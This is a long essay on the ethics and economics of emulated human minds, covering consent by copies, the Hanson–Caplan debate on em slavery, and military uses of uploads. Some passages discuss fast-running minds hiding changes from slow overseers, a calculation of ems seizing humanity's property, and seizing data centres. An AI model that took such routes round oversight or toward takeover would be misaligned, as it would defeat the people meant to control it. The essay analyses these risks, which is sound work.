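In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrain an adult only to prevent harm to others. A man who sells himself into slavery seems to harm only himself, but Mill still thought the law should refuse to enforce the sale. He reasoned that we leave people alone because we value their liberty, and this man uses his liberty to give up all his future liberty. "It is not freedom," Mill wrote, "to be allowed to alienate his freedom." He added that we normally assume an arrangement suits someone because he stays in it, but a slave cannot leave, so his staying is no evidence that the sale was good for him.

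Mill had made a related point in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). He thought that people are usually the best judges of their own interests, but only when they judge from experience and can change their minds, and that they are much worse at deciding irrevocably what will suit them in the distant future. This applies strongly to uploading, because people who sign a scanning contract have no experience of being a copy.

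One objection to Mill is that we let people do many irreversible things, such as donating a kidney. But a kidney donor still controls the rest of her life, and Mill's argument is against giving up control altogether. It is therefore weaker against an arrangement in which a copy must work for three months and then goes free.

Robert Nozick took the other side in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He held that people own themselves and may do anything to themselves, or let others do it, unless they have an obligation to a third party not to. When he asked whether a free system would let someone sell himself into slavery, he answered, "I believe that it would." On this view, a law against the sale is paternalistic. Suppose Martin, who has three weeks to live, had a disabled son and could pay for the boy's care by selling his scan. Mill would have to forbid the sale for the sake of Martin's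 own freedom, even though Martin would rather provide for his son.

That is a hard case for Mill. However, Nozick's permission covers only selling *oneself*, and his later theory of personal identity severely limits what that includes. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), he argued that a future person is you only if he continues you closely enough and nobody else continues you as well or better. Greta is still alive after the operation and continues herself better than any cookie could, so the cookie is somebody else, and Greta has sold another person. If the agency starts forty equally good copies of Joan after her death, they tie, and none of them is Joan. Together, Nozick's two books would allow the sale of one copy, started after the source's death, if a program can continue a person closely enough at all, but they would not support a business that depended on copying.

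A defender of the sale could argue instead that the source made the copy, or paid for it, and that people own what they make. The political theorist Susan Moller Okin objected in 1989 that if people own what they make, mothers own their children. She rejected Nozick's theory of property for this reason, and it seems an even better reason not to extend the theory to copies.

### When the copy objects

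Suppose Joan had signed a much clearer contract, under which forty copies of her would translate manuals for ten years. One copy wakes up, reads the first manual and refuses to do the work.

If the copy is a new person, she did not sign, so Joan would have had to consent on her behalf. Parents can consent to some things for a child, such as an operation, but they have to act for the child's benefit, and ten years of work on pump manuals would benefit the agency rather than the copy.

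The agency might reply that the copy has no complaint, because without the contract she wouldn't exist, and translating manuals is better than not existing. The philosopher Gregory Kavka examined a similar argument in 1982. He imagined a couple who have a child only because a rich man has paid them $50,000 to hand it over as a slave. The child's life is worth living, and it would otherwise never have been born, so it is hard to say that the parents made anyone worse off. Kavka still thought they had done wrong, and proposed a principle against creating a rational being merely as a means to something else. A simpler reply is that the agency can now either keep the copy working or let her stop, and the fact that she owes it her existence doesn't settle which it should do.

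If the copy is the same person as Joan, the woman who signed the agency's contract is also the one objecting to it. Her signature seems to strengthen the agency's position, but she has since changed her mind. People who volunteer for medical experiments may withdraw halfway through, and courts are generally more willing to make an employee who quits pay damages than to order her back to work. To hold Joan to the contract, the agency has to claim that her consent was irrevocable, so it faces Mill's objection again.

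We sometimes let people bind their future selves. Some psychiatric patients, while well, sign a Ulysses contract, which asks a hospital to treat them during their next episode even if they protest. These agreements are controversial, and their defenders argue that the illness impairs the patient's judgement, that the treatment is for her own good, and that the episode will end. The copy of Joan, however, is thinking clearly and gains nothing from the manuals. She also now knows what being a copy is like, which she didn't when she signed.

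Even if all forty copies are Joan, thirty-nine might be content to work while one refuses, and it would be strange to settle Joan's consent by majority vote. Each copy has to live through her own ten years, so the agency should ask each of them, whether they are one person or forty. The only likely exception is Nozick's single copy after death, which requires accepting both his view of self-ownership and his theory of identity.

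Asking the copy for consent is not enough. Acevedo's copies agree to work every time they wake because operators have found the lie that makes them agree. An agency that can restore Joan to the moment before a refusal can find the lie that works on her. Her agreement would mean something only if she knew the truth, nobody had erased her earlier refusals, and she could stop later. An agency that accepted all these conditions would be her employer, able to sell her translations but not her.

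### Copies that live for an afternoon

Short-lived copies would make consent much harder to judge. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a future economy of emulated minds, or "ems". He expects that ems will often make copies called "spurs", which do one task for a few hours and then end or retire.

Suppose Joan has won her freedom and owns her own machine. At noon she makes a copy to check the index of a long manual. The copy finishes at five, hands over a list of errors and is due for deletion. She remembers deciding to do this and probably still accepts the reasons. No employer is involved and nobody has lied, so the only thing left to object to is the deletion.

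Hanson suggests that ems might not think of this as death. They might instead ask whether they want to remember the afternoon, as somebody might not mind forgetting a dull party. The philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar comparison in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), using sleeping pills he had taken. He stayed awake for an hour after taking one, but the next morning he could not remember the second half of that hour. The man lying awake at the end of the hour was therefore having thoughts that nobody would remember, and Parfit did not think he had much to fear. If memory and character are what matter in survival, the copy at five o'clock is in nearly the same position, because nearly everything she cares about will continue in the Joan who made her.

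The comparison has limits. Parfit woke up with the same brain, and people who think survival depends on the brain, or on one unbroken stream of experience, will say that he survived but a deleted copy dies. The length of time also matters. Forgetting an afternoon is trivial, but a copy who spends ten years on a project may learn Portuguese, fall in love and come to disagree with the woman who made her, and deleting her would be nothing like forgetting a party. Nobody has found the point between five hours and ten years at which deleting a copy stops being comparable to forgetting.

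The sensible safeguard is to ask the copy again at five. If she is content to end, it's hard to say who is wronged. If she objects, the noon decision should not bind her, for the same reasons that Joan's contract should not bind the forty translators. Joan can instead pause and store her, which costs far less than running her, and they can work out the rest later. Joan has fairly little reason to cheat, since she and the copy were the same person five hours earlier, but a company that needed the hardware for its next job would have a reason not to ask. Hanson also expects competition to favour ems who don't mind ending. A company that picked only such people would get sincere agreement from its copies, but this would not show that most people would agree.

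### Whether a thousand copies make a thousand wrongs

If forcing one copy of Joan to work is wrong, forcing a thousand seems a thousand times worse. In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Adrian Kent gives some reasons to doubt this kind of multiplication, though he writes about good lives, not wrongs.

Kent imagines Alice, who is twenty-one and dying of a disease that has not damaged her brain. Technicians scan her and simulate the rest of her life on sealed computers, in a world with company and plenty to do. They can run this simulation N times, with every run identical down to the random numbers, or they can scan N different people and give each of them one equally good life. If each life has value V, both plans are worth N times V. Scanning a brain would probably cost far more than copying a file, so a planner who accepts this calculation should choose a billion Alices over a billion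 different people.

Kent finds this hard to accept and names two ways of rejecting it. The first, "replication futility", is the view that running Alice's life again adds nothing, because the universe already contains it. The second, "replication inferiority", is the view that the repeats may add something, but N runs of Alice's life are still worth less than N different lives. Kent also notes that Parfit judged splitting into two people to be about as good as ordinary survival, even though it doubles the years ahead, and he reads this as leaning towards futility.

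His reasons do not all carry over to suffering. One is fairness, since it seems unjust to give Alice N lives when N people could have had one each. Fairness has the opposite implication for suffering, because concentrating it all on one person seems worse than spreading it out. Another reason is that a universe with a billion Alices is less interesting than one with a billion individuals. That may count against making more happy Alices, but the repetitiveness of victims' pain would hardly excuse torturing them.

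The argument that does carry over is that if consciousness depends only on how information is processed, perfectly identical runs might together produce a single experience, so a thousand identical pains would be one pain. Kent supports this by asking how we would count the runs. If someone splits every wire in a computer lengthwise, it is unclear whether there is now one computation or two.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has also written on emulation, defended the opposite view in "Quantity of Experience" (2006). He argued that two brains in the same state have two experiences, so if both are in pain, there is twice as much pain. Suppose the universe is so large that every possible human experience happens somewhere by chance. If identical experiences counted only once, torturing somebody would add no suffering, because that exact pain would already exist elsewhere, and nobody would have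 a reason to prevent it. Bostrom thought this was absurd. Nobody knows whether the universe is that large, but his argument is persuasive anyway, because it would be very odd if the case against torture depended on the size of the universe.

Even if Kent's futility view is right, it would rarely help the owner of working copies. He extends it to almost identical runs, such as two lives that differ only in the shade of a pixel seen for a moment. Joan's copies, each with her own manual, diverge far more than that. In "Lena", Acevedo's copies are most alike in the first minutes, when they are cheerful and asking what the date is. By the time they revolt, they have spent hundreds of hours on different jobs. If repeated experiences count for less, that would apply much more to the cheerful first minutes than to the later misery.

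An owner could try to keep a thousand copies identical by giving them all the same inputs, but they would then all produce the same translation. The greater danger is that the owner could define "similar" too loosely. Kent offers no formula for how alike two lives must be before the second counts for less, and the owner would have an interest in judging all the copies to be alike. Kent also warns that applying such measures to living people could become a coded way to dehumanise groups someone dislikes.

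## Would it be profitable to own emulated workers?

Even if the law let a translation agency own forty copies of Joan, the agency might do better to hire them. Owning a worker pays only if she brings in more than a hired one would, after the costs of watching her and making her work. *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) gives the most detailed account of what emulated workers would earn, and it implies that owning them would usually pay badly. The economist Bryan Caplan read the same book and concluded that most emulated minds would be slaves.

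### How copying lowers pay

In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that wages fall to near subsistence, the bare cost of staying alive, whenever population can grow faster than the economy. Industrial countries escaped this because their output grew faster than their populations. Hanson thinks emulation would push wages back down to subsistence. A human worker takes twenty years to raise, but a company with a spare computer can copy a trained emulated worker immediately. For an emulated worker, subsistence is the cost of computing, power and cooling.

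In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, an interview from before the book, Hanson divided an em's wage into three parts. The first is the cost of renting and running the hardware. The second is the cost of training one em for the job, divided by the number of copies made from it. If training costs $200,000 and ten thousand copies are made, it adds $20 to each copy's wage. The third is whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for that kind of job.

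Suppose that a copy of Joan costs $10,000 a year to run, and that when a thousand copies are working, clients pay $100,000 a year for each one's translations. Further copies would have to take less urgent work, so every additional thousand would lower that pay by $10,000.

| Copies at work | Yearly pay for each copy's work | Left after running costs, per copy | Left after running costs, all copies |
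|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $90,000 | $90 million |
| 5,000 | $60,000 | $50,000 | $250 million |
| 7,000 | $40,000 | $30,000 | $210 million |
| 9,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $90 million |
| 10,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $0 |

If anyone can start another copy, people will keep doing so until there are ten thousand copies and the pay has fallen to the running cost of $10,000. Talented workers' pay falls too, because a brilliant lawyer is as easy to copy as a mediocre one. In passages that Caplan quotes, Hanson expects most of today's extra pay for cleverness or good health to disappear, and he expects employers to hire more lawyers and fewer janitors once lawyers no longer cost more.

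Hanson assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organised to avoid competing. Joan's copies would do best as a group if they stopped at five thousand, but then copies of some other translator could take the remaining work. A government could set a minimum wage, but Hanson told io9 that businesses would evade it with hidden copies and that stopping them might take draconian enforcement. The calculation also assumes that AI programs are not already translating the manuals for less.

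Hanson expects pay to stay above the running cost. Once a thousand scanned people are competing for jobs and engineers have found a thousand useful adjustments to their minds, he expects almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. For Joan, that means up to about $40,000.

### When owning a worker pays

Suppose the laboratory owns the only scan of Joan, and nobody else translates pump manuals as well as she does. It would run five thousand copies and keep $250 million a year. The money comes from her scarcity, so a free Joan who controlled her own scan could also run only five thousand copies and collect the same amount. Ownership transfers that $250 million from her to the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a strong incentive to own her.

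Now suppose an equally good translator, Peter, publishes his scan, and copies of Peter who are free will work for anyone who covers their running costs. The pay for the work falls to $10,000. The laboratory still pays Joan nothing, but running her hardware costs as much as hiring a copy of Peter, so owning her saves it nothing. In the io9 interview, Hanson said that slavery offers little profit when wages are near subsistence, and that higher wages were what "enticed slavers".

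The economist Evsey Domar made a similar argument in 1970 about Russia, where landlords and the state tied peasants to the land in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Land was plentiful and workers were scarce, so free peasants could have demanded good terms or left. Where workers are abundant, a landlord can hire them for a bare living and has little reason to own them. Domar knew that politics also mattered, because serfdom declined in western Europe even though the Black Death had made workers scarce there too.

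An owner's profit depends on how far wages are above subsistence. A commenter on Hanson's blog imagined ems earning 0.1% more than they cost to run. For Joan, that would be $10 a year, and almost any spending on guards or monitoring would use it up. But at the top of Hanson's range, an owner would get $30,000 a year from each copy, and a company with a million copies would get $30 billion. Some of that might go on training, but plenty would be left to pay overseers. So Hanson's statement in the book that low wages "remove most profits from slave ownership" holds at the bottom of his range but looks doubtful at the top.

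The profit from owning ems also depends on what free ems are willing to do. Hanson points out that a copy who works for eight hours and then ends needs only a third as much hardware per hour worked as an em who works for eight hours and rests for sixteen. An owner could get this saving by deleting each copy at the end of her shift. If free workers refused to live like that because they objected to short-lived copies, the owner would have a large advantage. Hanson expects free ems to accept it. In his scenario, slavery is unprofitable partly because free workers already agree to most of what a slave owner would demand.

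Slavery should be easy to suppress where it saves producers very little money. Another reader of Hanson's blog compared a product made by slaves for $1,000 with one made by free workers for $1,000.01. Slight distaste among customers or a small risk of a fine would be enough to end the trade. Laws would have to be much stricter in the early years, when there are few good scans and the owner of one stands to lose $250 million.

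### Caplan's prediction of mass slavery

Caplan and Hanson argued on their blogs through the summer of 2016. Caplan expects a large majority of ems to be effectively slaves, with little human personality, and gave his reasons in July.

He thinks that we evolved to feel sympathy for other humans because it helped us cooperate, and that most people would not see ems as human, so the law would not protect them. The makers could then consider only their own interests when deciding which brains to copy and what conditions the copies wake up in. They would pick docile minds. To learn exactly what those minds can do, they would start a few dozen copies and give them life-or-death reasons to excel. They could then tell every other copy to match the results or suffer terrible pain. As the em economy grew, treating ems kindly would cost more and more, and workers selected for docility would be unlikely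 to rebel.

The test copies are meant to show an owner how much work he can demand. Someone who has watched thirty copies of Joan translate the same manual knows how long it takes her. Without such knowledge, slave owners risked setting quotas that their slaves could not meet and then having to punish them for failing. Caplan (2016) observes that an owner who threatened to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill 90% of his slaves. Caplan thinks this is one reason why owners often added rewards to their threats.

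The claim about sympathy is the least certain part of the argument. Caplan expects people to treat ems about as they treat videogame characters, and Caplan (2016) cites *Twilight Zone* episodes in which attitudes change once somebody turns out to be a machine. A reader objected that this is very weak evidence, and mentioned a story whose hero is racked with guilt after hurting a robot that shrieks. Real behaviour is mixed. Owners of broken Sony robot dogs have held temple funerals for them in Japan, while people who believe that pigs suffer still buy bacon from factory farms. But Caplan's argument doesn't require everyone to be indifferent, because current law already gives uploads almost no protection. They would be vulnerable unless sympathy was strong enough to change the law.

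Hanson, in *Caplan Debate Status*, replies that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment or have been killed against their will. This is a fair point about people at the height of their careers, whom Hanson expects to go first, but it is less reassuring about someone like Martin Szabo, who had weeks to live and accepted whatever terms were on the tablet. Even volunteers who rightly trust the first company could be mistreated by whoever buys its assets.

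### Four ways to divide control

Caplan had told Hanson to read the literature on the economics of slavery. Hanson did, and reported on it in Hanson, in *The Future of Slavery*. He treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate rights, and describes four ways of dividing them:

- Under **full control**, the owner decides almost everything the worker does, takes what she produces and threatens her with pain. Slaves who rowed galleys, dug silver or picked cotton lived like this.
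- Under **mixed control**, the worker decides many details herself, the owner rarely hurts her, and she keeps some income, with which she may eventually buy her freedom. This was more common for domestic slaves and for those in complex jobs.
- Under **debt**, she has to pay off a loan but mostly chooses her own job and home.
- Under **ransom**, she or her associates buy the rights back, often with borrowed money.

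Full control suits simple work that an overseer can check at a glance. A worker who has to pay attention, use her judgement or be pleasant to customers can do the job badly without anyone noticing, so her owner needs her cooperation. *The Labor Supply of the Early Roman Empire* gives the example of Roman owners, who freed slaves so often that slaves had a reason to cooperate and behave like free workers. Hanson expects most em jobs to be complex, so he thinks full control would be rare. He also doubts that mixed control or debt would work much better on slaves than on free people, and concludes that for most jobs "debt should be good enough".

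Hanson adds that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, about 10% in the Roman Empire and the US South. The economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) replied in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* that slaves were at least 25% of the population in the Southern states, and 57% in South Carolina. A reply on Hanson's blog explained that the 10% referred to the whole United States. Hansen also disputed the suggestion that failed credit markets had kept owners from turning slaves into debtors, since historians have documented well-developed credit markets for buying slaves. Hansen's correction does not affect the explanation Hanson had thought more likely, that full control was especially productive on plantations. That explanation implies that debt was not good enough for owners when the work was easy to check.

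The history of slavery is a poor guide to how many ems would be enslaved. According to Hanson, owners got most of their slaves through war, because raising children was too slow an investment at the interest rates of the time. Copying ems removes this limit. Hanson says that if slavery is legal and someone enslaves even one productive em, copies of that em could fill a whole slave sector.

### Can terror produce skilled work?

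Hanson's first reply, in *Caplan on Age of Em*, was that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine physical labour. He wrote that the best comparison for ems is the few hundred most productive people alive today, whom nobody motivates with torture. Caplan answered that motivation researchers study people who are free to quit. An employer who tortured them would lose them, so their experience isn't evidence of what would happen if they couldn't leave.

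Caplan is right about this gap in the evidence, but his own evidence is thin. His main example is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked in fear of execution and built a bomb quickly. They took about four years, with the help of stolen American plans. The Manhattan Project took about three years without such plans, and its scientists could resign, as Joseph Rotblat did in 1944. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union was poorer and had just come through a devastating war. Still, it gives no reason to think the threat of execution made the physicists better at physics. Stalin also rewarded the successful ones with cars, houses and prizes.

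One of Caplan's readers argued more generally that slaves should be at least as productive as free workers, because an owner can offer every reward that an employer can and also inflict pain. But rewards depend on trust. Joan can sue or leave if an employer doesn't pay a promised bonus, whereas an owner who promises her freedom after ten good years can restore her from an earlier backup in the ninth year and make the promise again. A clever worker would realise this, and the promise would no longer motivate her. Roman slaves could believe in manumission because they saw other slaves freed, but Joan has only the owner's word for what happened to her other copies. For rewards to work, the owner would have to give up some of his power in a way she could verify, which would bring the arrangement closer to employment.

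Adam Smith also thought slave labour was inefficient, calling it "in the end the dearest of any" because somebody who can own nothing has no interest in working hard (quoted in DarwinCatholic, 2009). He thought slavery survived because people wish to dominate others. If he was right, some people would own copies of Joan even at a loss, and Hanson's argument about profit would not apply to them.

### Watching workers who think a thousand times faster

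An owner could use Caplan's test copies to learn how long a pump manual takes, but would learn much less from them about a job that changes from month to month. Peter McCluskey, who also reviewed Hanson's book, raised this problem in a comment on Caplan's July post.

Hanson expects a typical em to run at about a thousand times human speed, so it would experience about 2.7 years in one calendar day. McCluskey compares ems whose owner checks on them every morning to ships' crews in the age of sail, many of whom were left alone for less time on long voyages. While the owner sleeps for eight hours, his workers have eleven months in which they may change the product, replace their managers and hide the evidence. McCluskey doubts that slavery has ever worked well under such conditions. He also thinks that a company whose managers had to wait for a human owner to decide would lose to one whose managers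 could decide for themselves.

The owner can sometimes avoid this problem by running many slow copies instead of one fast one. Hanson estimates that running costs are roughly proportional to speed, so a thousand copies at normal speed cost about as much as one copy at a thousand times that speed. If the job is to produce a thousand separate manuals, the owner can use slow copies and check their work every evening. Slow copies don't help when each decision depends on the one before, as in designing a new pump, or when a rival's fast team will finish first.

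The owner could also appoint overseers who run as fast as the workers, but they would have to be ems themselves, and McCluskey expects em managers to sympathise with em workers as human managers do with human ones. The owner might even upload himself as an overseer. But after one calendar day his copy would have spent nearly three years among the workers, and would have his own reasons to dislike a law that lets people own ems. The monitoring problem therefore protects ems in fast jobs that need judgement far more than it protects translators, whose pages an owner can sample at any time.

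### Choosing docile minds

An owner with sufficiently obedient workers would hardly need to watch them. Caplan asked in his first critique why anyone would copy people other than the most "robot-like", meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who serve their employers without complaint. He later added that docile slaves are more profitable because the owner saves the cost of frightening them. American slave owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers", who beat them into submission, but an owner of emulated workers could start by copying someone who had never rebelled.

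Hanson looked for evidence that employers or slave owners had valued docility, and found little. Records of slave prices in the American South show that buyers paid more for youth, artisan skills and a guarantee that the slave would not run away, but he found no data on docility itself. In personality research, docility is correlated with agreeableness, which helps in most jobs, and more strongly with neuroticism, which hurts. Hanson argues in *My Caplan Turing Test* that docility would be worth putting first only if rebellions were frequent and costly. In that case, the owner would either bear the losses from rebellions or settle for extremely docile workers who lack initiative, and free workers would have the advantage either way.

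This argument is good for whole populations but much weaker when workers can be copied. Docile people tend to be less productive, but an owner needs to find only one exception to copy, someone who is brilliant, inventive and happy to do as she is told. He could search among billions of people, and such workers probably exist in most professions. However, someone who gladly works twelve hours a day for her running costs would do so as a free employee too, so the owner would gain very little by enslaving her.

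People other than employers might also choose docile minds. *Uploading Brain into Computer* recommends, for public safety, that the first person uploaded be passive and averse to conflict. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 18*, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* raises the possibility that digital minds might be much like slaves, even if not literally slaves, and that their makers might select minds that like being in that position. In *Age of Em Criticism*, Hanson reports the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's fear that selection would continue until ems thought about nothing but their task, without breaks, friends or daydreams.

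Much of the disagreement between Caplan and Hanson is about how far this selection would go. Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book, and Caplan judged 80% of the claims wrong. Hanson counted 63% from Caplan's list, and attributed half of those judgments to Caplan's belief that ems would be literally robot-like, never disagreeing with one another and never needing an excuse. Hanson expects ems to be agreeable workaholics, so he and Caplan disagree less about what ems would be like at work than about whether they would have any life outside it.

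### If the workers feel nothing

Caplan doubts that ems would be conscious. If they aren't, he considers the scenario he predicts "a great outcome", because humans would be extremely rich and safe, and even a tortured em would feel nothing.

In a shorter assessment of the book, Caplan accepts that if ems are conscious, their lives will be "hard, if not hellish". His economic argument doesn't depend on whether they are conscious, because an owner needs only their work. So if Caplan is wrong about consciousness, prices and profits would be the same, and no one could detect the mistake from them. When a reader asked which part of the brain engineers would leave out to get all of a person's abilities without the experience, Caplan did not name one.

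The promise that humans would be safe also depends on docility. Caplan calculates that if ems had ordinary human personalities, and each generation of them had only a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property, the risk would be about 40% in a calendar year, because so many generations would pass in that time. He made up the 0.5%, so the exact result means little, but the calculation shows why he needs the ems to be obedient as well as unconscious, since workers who felt nothing could still take everything their owner had.

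### Being owned and being free but poor

If Hanson is right, slavery would be rare because free ems would be nearly as cheap as slaves, but their freedom might not be worth much. Another reader of Hanson's blog imagined a landlord who rents computer time to the highest bidder. A brilliant, driven em works for herself and pays nearly everything she earns in rent. She isn't a slave in any of Hanson's four senses, but if another em outbids her, she stops running. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* describes a similar end for an em whose mind has grown too inflexible to cover its costs.

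Debt can leave a worker with even less. Suppose Joan buys her freedom from the laboratory with a $50,000 loan at 5% interest. She earns $10,500 a year and costs $10,000 to run, which leaves $500 to pay $2,500 in annual interest, so her debt grows every year until she dies or defaults. The lender takes the same $500 that an owner would have taken. Hanson's phrase "good enough" is accurate for the lender, and he says that most people in slavery today are in some form of debt bondage.

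Hanson thinks poor ems could still live well in some ways. Virtual comforts cost very little compared with running a brain, so an em on a subsistence wage need not be hungry, ill or dirty, and could spend her free time somewhere beautiful. In his review on Bayesian Investor, McCluskey suggests that ems could just as plausibly be called rich people with high living expenses. But an owner could provide the same comforts if doing so made his workers more productive, and could also take them away.

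A free Joan differs from an enslaved one in what other people may do to her. She can turn down a document that she thinks will get someone killed, and nobody may restore her to her state that morning and ask again. She can change employers, keep her scan private, and have her daughter to visit. If rising demand pushes up pay, she gets the increase. These rights would matter a great deal to her even if her income were no higher than a slave's. One reader replied to Hanson that competition might push free ems to pay someone to hurt them when they slacked, if pain made them more productive. That would be horrible, but a free em could cancel the arrangement and accept the loss of income.

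Freedom usually also lets people work less. Econlib describes how people freed from American slavery took part of their gain as leisure, which at first reduced the South's output. Free ems on subsistence wages could not afford many days off, but they could slow down, which nobody has been able to do before. At a thousandth of normal speed, Joan would cost about $10 a year to run. If she had no debts and had saved $500, she could lose her job and keep running for fifty calendar years, which she would experience as eighteen days. If she were owned, she would have no savings, and her owner would decide whether she got those eighteen days.

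## How could states and armies use emulated minds?

If free emulated translators will work for their running costs, a company gains little by owning Joan. A government at war may still want her because it needs an answer before morning or wants to know what she has read in the enemy's files.

### Analysts, operators, soldiers and prisoners

A government that conscripts Joan to read intercepted Russian messages can start a thousand copies of her on a busy night. It can also run them fast. At a hundred times normal speed, Joan would have fifty days to work on a crisis that ministers must handle in twelve hours. *The Impact of Running People on Computers* points out that an operator could also back someone up when she is thinking best, then give that same fresh mind an hour on each new problem.

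Speed helps less when the work involves waiting. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* expects emulated minds to make good use of extra speed, but notes that Amdahl's law limits the gain. Under this principle from computing, speeding up one part of a job cannot save more time than that part took. Suppose an assessment takes Joan nine days of reading and one day of waiting for a satellite to pass over a naval base. Running her a thousand times faster cuts the nine days to thirteen minutes, but she still waits a day for the satellite. Sandberg (2018) warns that fast decisions may be worse because they rest on little data. The copies also share Joan's blind spots. If she misreads a Russian idiom, all thousand will probably misread it, so their agreement gives a minister little more evidence than Joan's opinion alone.

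Early emulated analysts would also be expensive. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 forum post written with help from an AI model, estimates that an emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour and run at no more than about five times normal speed. One analyst working around the clock would therefore cost about $175 million to $700 million a year.

An emulated pilot needs no oxygen or ejector seat. If her computer fits inside the aircraft, she also needs no radio link, which an enemy could jam. But the first emulated pilots would run on computers that fill a data centre, so they would have to fly by radio, as human drone pilots already do. An emulation who attacks or defends computer networks could work from the data centre. She would also gain more from running faster. At a thousand times normal speed, a ten-minute missile flight would seem to last about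 a week. A pilot's aircraft would still turn no faster, but a network specialist could spend the whole week looking for a flaw in the enemy's software.

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), Eckersley, then chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, discussed armed drones. He thought that a strong norm of having a human approve each target might limit the harm drones do, but not if the human simply approved everything. An army could give an upload that role and say that a human was still deciding. If she refused a target, the army could restore her to an earlier state and ask again.

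Infantry would benefit most from backups. An army could train one soldier for five years, copy her into a thousand robot bodies, and restart any copy whose body the enemy destroyed. The restored copy would lose her memories since the last save, and the army would still have to build her a new body, which copying her wouldn't speed up. She also wouldn't know what had killed her unless she had managed to transmit it, so she might walk into the same ambush. Commanders could also use backups to conceal a massacre. Restoring a soldier to that morning's save would spare her the memory and remove a witness.

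An enemy who stole Joan's file would have everything she had read up to her last save. Interrogators could start five hundred copies and try something different on each, such as a kind officer, a staged rescue or a forged message from her daughter. No copy would know what had failed on the others. But interrogators often catch lies by comparing prisoners' stories, and this works badly on copies because all five hundred would tell any cover story Joan had prepared before her capture. Her knowledge would also go out of date. Her own government could encrypt her file, keep her as ignorant as possible, or order her to delete herself if intruders got in, so the risk of capture would make even her own side treat her worse.

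### Why emulation might be safer on slower computers

Whether these uses would destabilise the world depends partly on how suddenly they arrived. Eckersley and Sandberg asked in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014) whether emulation has predictable features that could make it catastrophic, and whether policy could make it safer. They concluded that the danger probably depends on the order in which researchers solve the problems that lead up to emulation. Broadly, they think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because computers would be slower and the effects more gradual.

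The last advance needed to emulate a mind could be in scanning, neuroscience or computing power. If it is computing power, the first emulation may need one of the largest computers in the world, and the army that owns it would gain one planner. Cheaper chips would then add a few more each year, while rivals and legislators watch. If the last advance is instead a discovery about synapses, and computers have been cheap for decades, the laboratory that makes it could run millions of emulated people within days, or a smaller number extremely fast.

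Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 random scenarios for when the computing power, neuroscience and scanning needed for emulation would arrive. Computing power came last in 56% of them, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. When computing came last, a million dollars bought at most one emulation running at normal speed on the day the technology arrived. When neuroscience or scanning came last, it often bought up to a thousand, and in extreme cases billions. Warning time also depended on which came last. If it is computing, emulated mice and other small animals should appear well before emulated humans, but a breakthrough in neuroscience could come after years of little apparent progress.

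The percentages come largely from Sandberg's guesses, and he advises taking them "with a great deal of salt". The link between cheap computers and a sudden start is much more certain, because it follows from arithmetic. He had earlier made a similar argument about AI in a talk with Carl Shulman, which he summarised in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010).

Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. They are less confident about this second prediction, which they acknowledge depends more on the scenario. A large first population would probably include many different people, not just those one army had picked. But the suggestion is in tension with their advice about speed. If thousands of brains have been scanned before neuroscience catches up, neuroscience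 arrives last, which in Sandberg's model leads to a sudden start.

Hurrying is also risky, because it leaves less time to write laws and because research on the brain might help someone build a dangerous AI. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* describes an event where Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who works on emulation, discussed the AI risk with Sandberg. They concluded that emulation research might not help AI much, since it need not reveal how the brain's algorithms work. Both men want emulation to succeed, though, and a useful discovery about synapses would be hard to keep from AI researchers.

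### Stealing computers instead of territory

Eckersley and Sandberg think the danger also depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They judge emulation comparatively safe if owners can in practice stop others from using their processors, but expect it to destabilise relations between states if processor time is easy to steal.

An invading army gains land and factories, but the people who worked there may resist or flee. An attacker who takes over a data centre full of emulated minds can delete them and immediately run copies of its own people on the undamaged machines, so its population grows by as much as the victim's falls. Eckersley told Open Philanthropy that an emulation with a thousand times the resources could have a thousand times the capacity, because it would make more copies of itself, all with the same goal and little need for managers.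 Each successful takeover would therefore give the attacker more workers to carry out the next one.

This gives even peaceful governments a reason to attack. If two states can each completely disable the other by striking first, and each thinks there is a 10% chance in any year that the other will strike, then a state that waits can expect a better than even chance of being disabled within seven years. Each can also work out that the other is making this calculation, which makes a strike more likely. Eckersley listed this fear among the main risks of emulation, and added that such attacks might escalate in ways nobody had anticipated. Secure computers remove most of the problem, because a state that can survive a first strike does not need to attack first.

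It is still uncertain whether computers can be made that secure. In 2020, American officials found that Russian intelligence had broken into the networks of several federal departments through a tampered software update from a company called SolarWinds. The intruders had been reading emails for months, but the departments kept their computers. Breaking into a system seems much easier than taking it from its owner and keeping it. That difficulty offers some protection against the theft of processors, but none against the theft of scans, because an intruder only needs to copy a scan once.

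Eckersley and Sandberg apply the same test to openness. If emulations can run on secure computers, they think publishing the technology would make it safer, because many countries would get it at about the same time and outsiders could check the software for hidden controls. If computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure, publication may be more dangerous, because anyone able to steal a machine would have a working emulation to run on it. They tentatively favour the first possibility, so they recommend open research and free software.

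Researchers have to decide whether to publish before they know which possibility is true, and they can't take back what they publish. Secrecy lets them publish later, but in the meantime it could give one government a long lead. Openness would also need to be limited to the software and exclude people's scans. Acevedo's troubles in "Lena" began when his scan became public, and any army could use a soldier whose scan was public.

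### An army of one person

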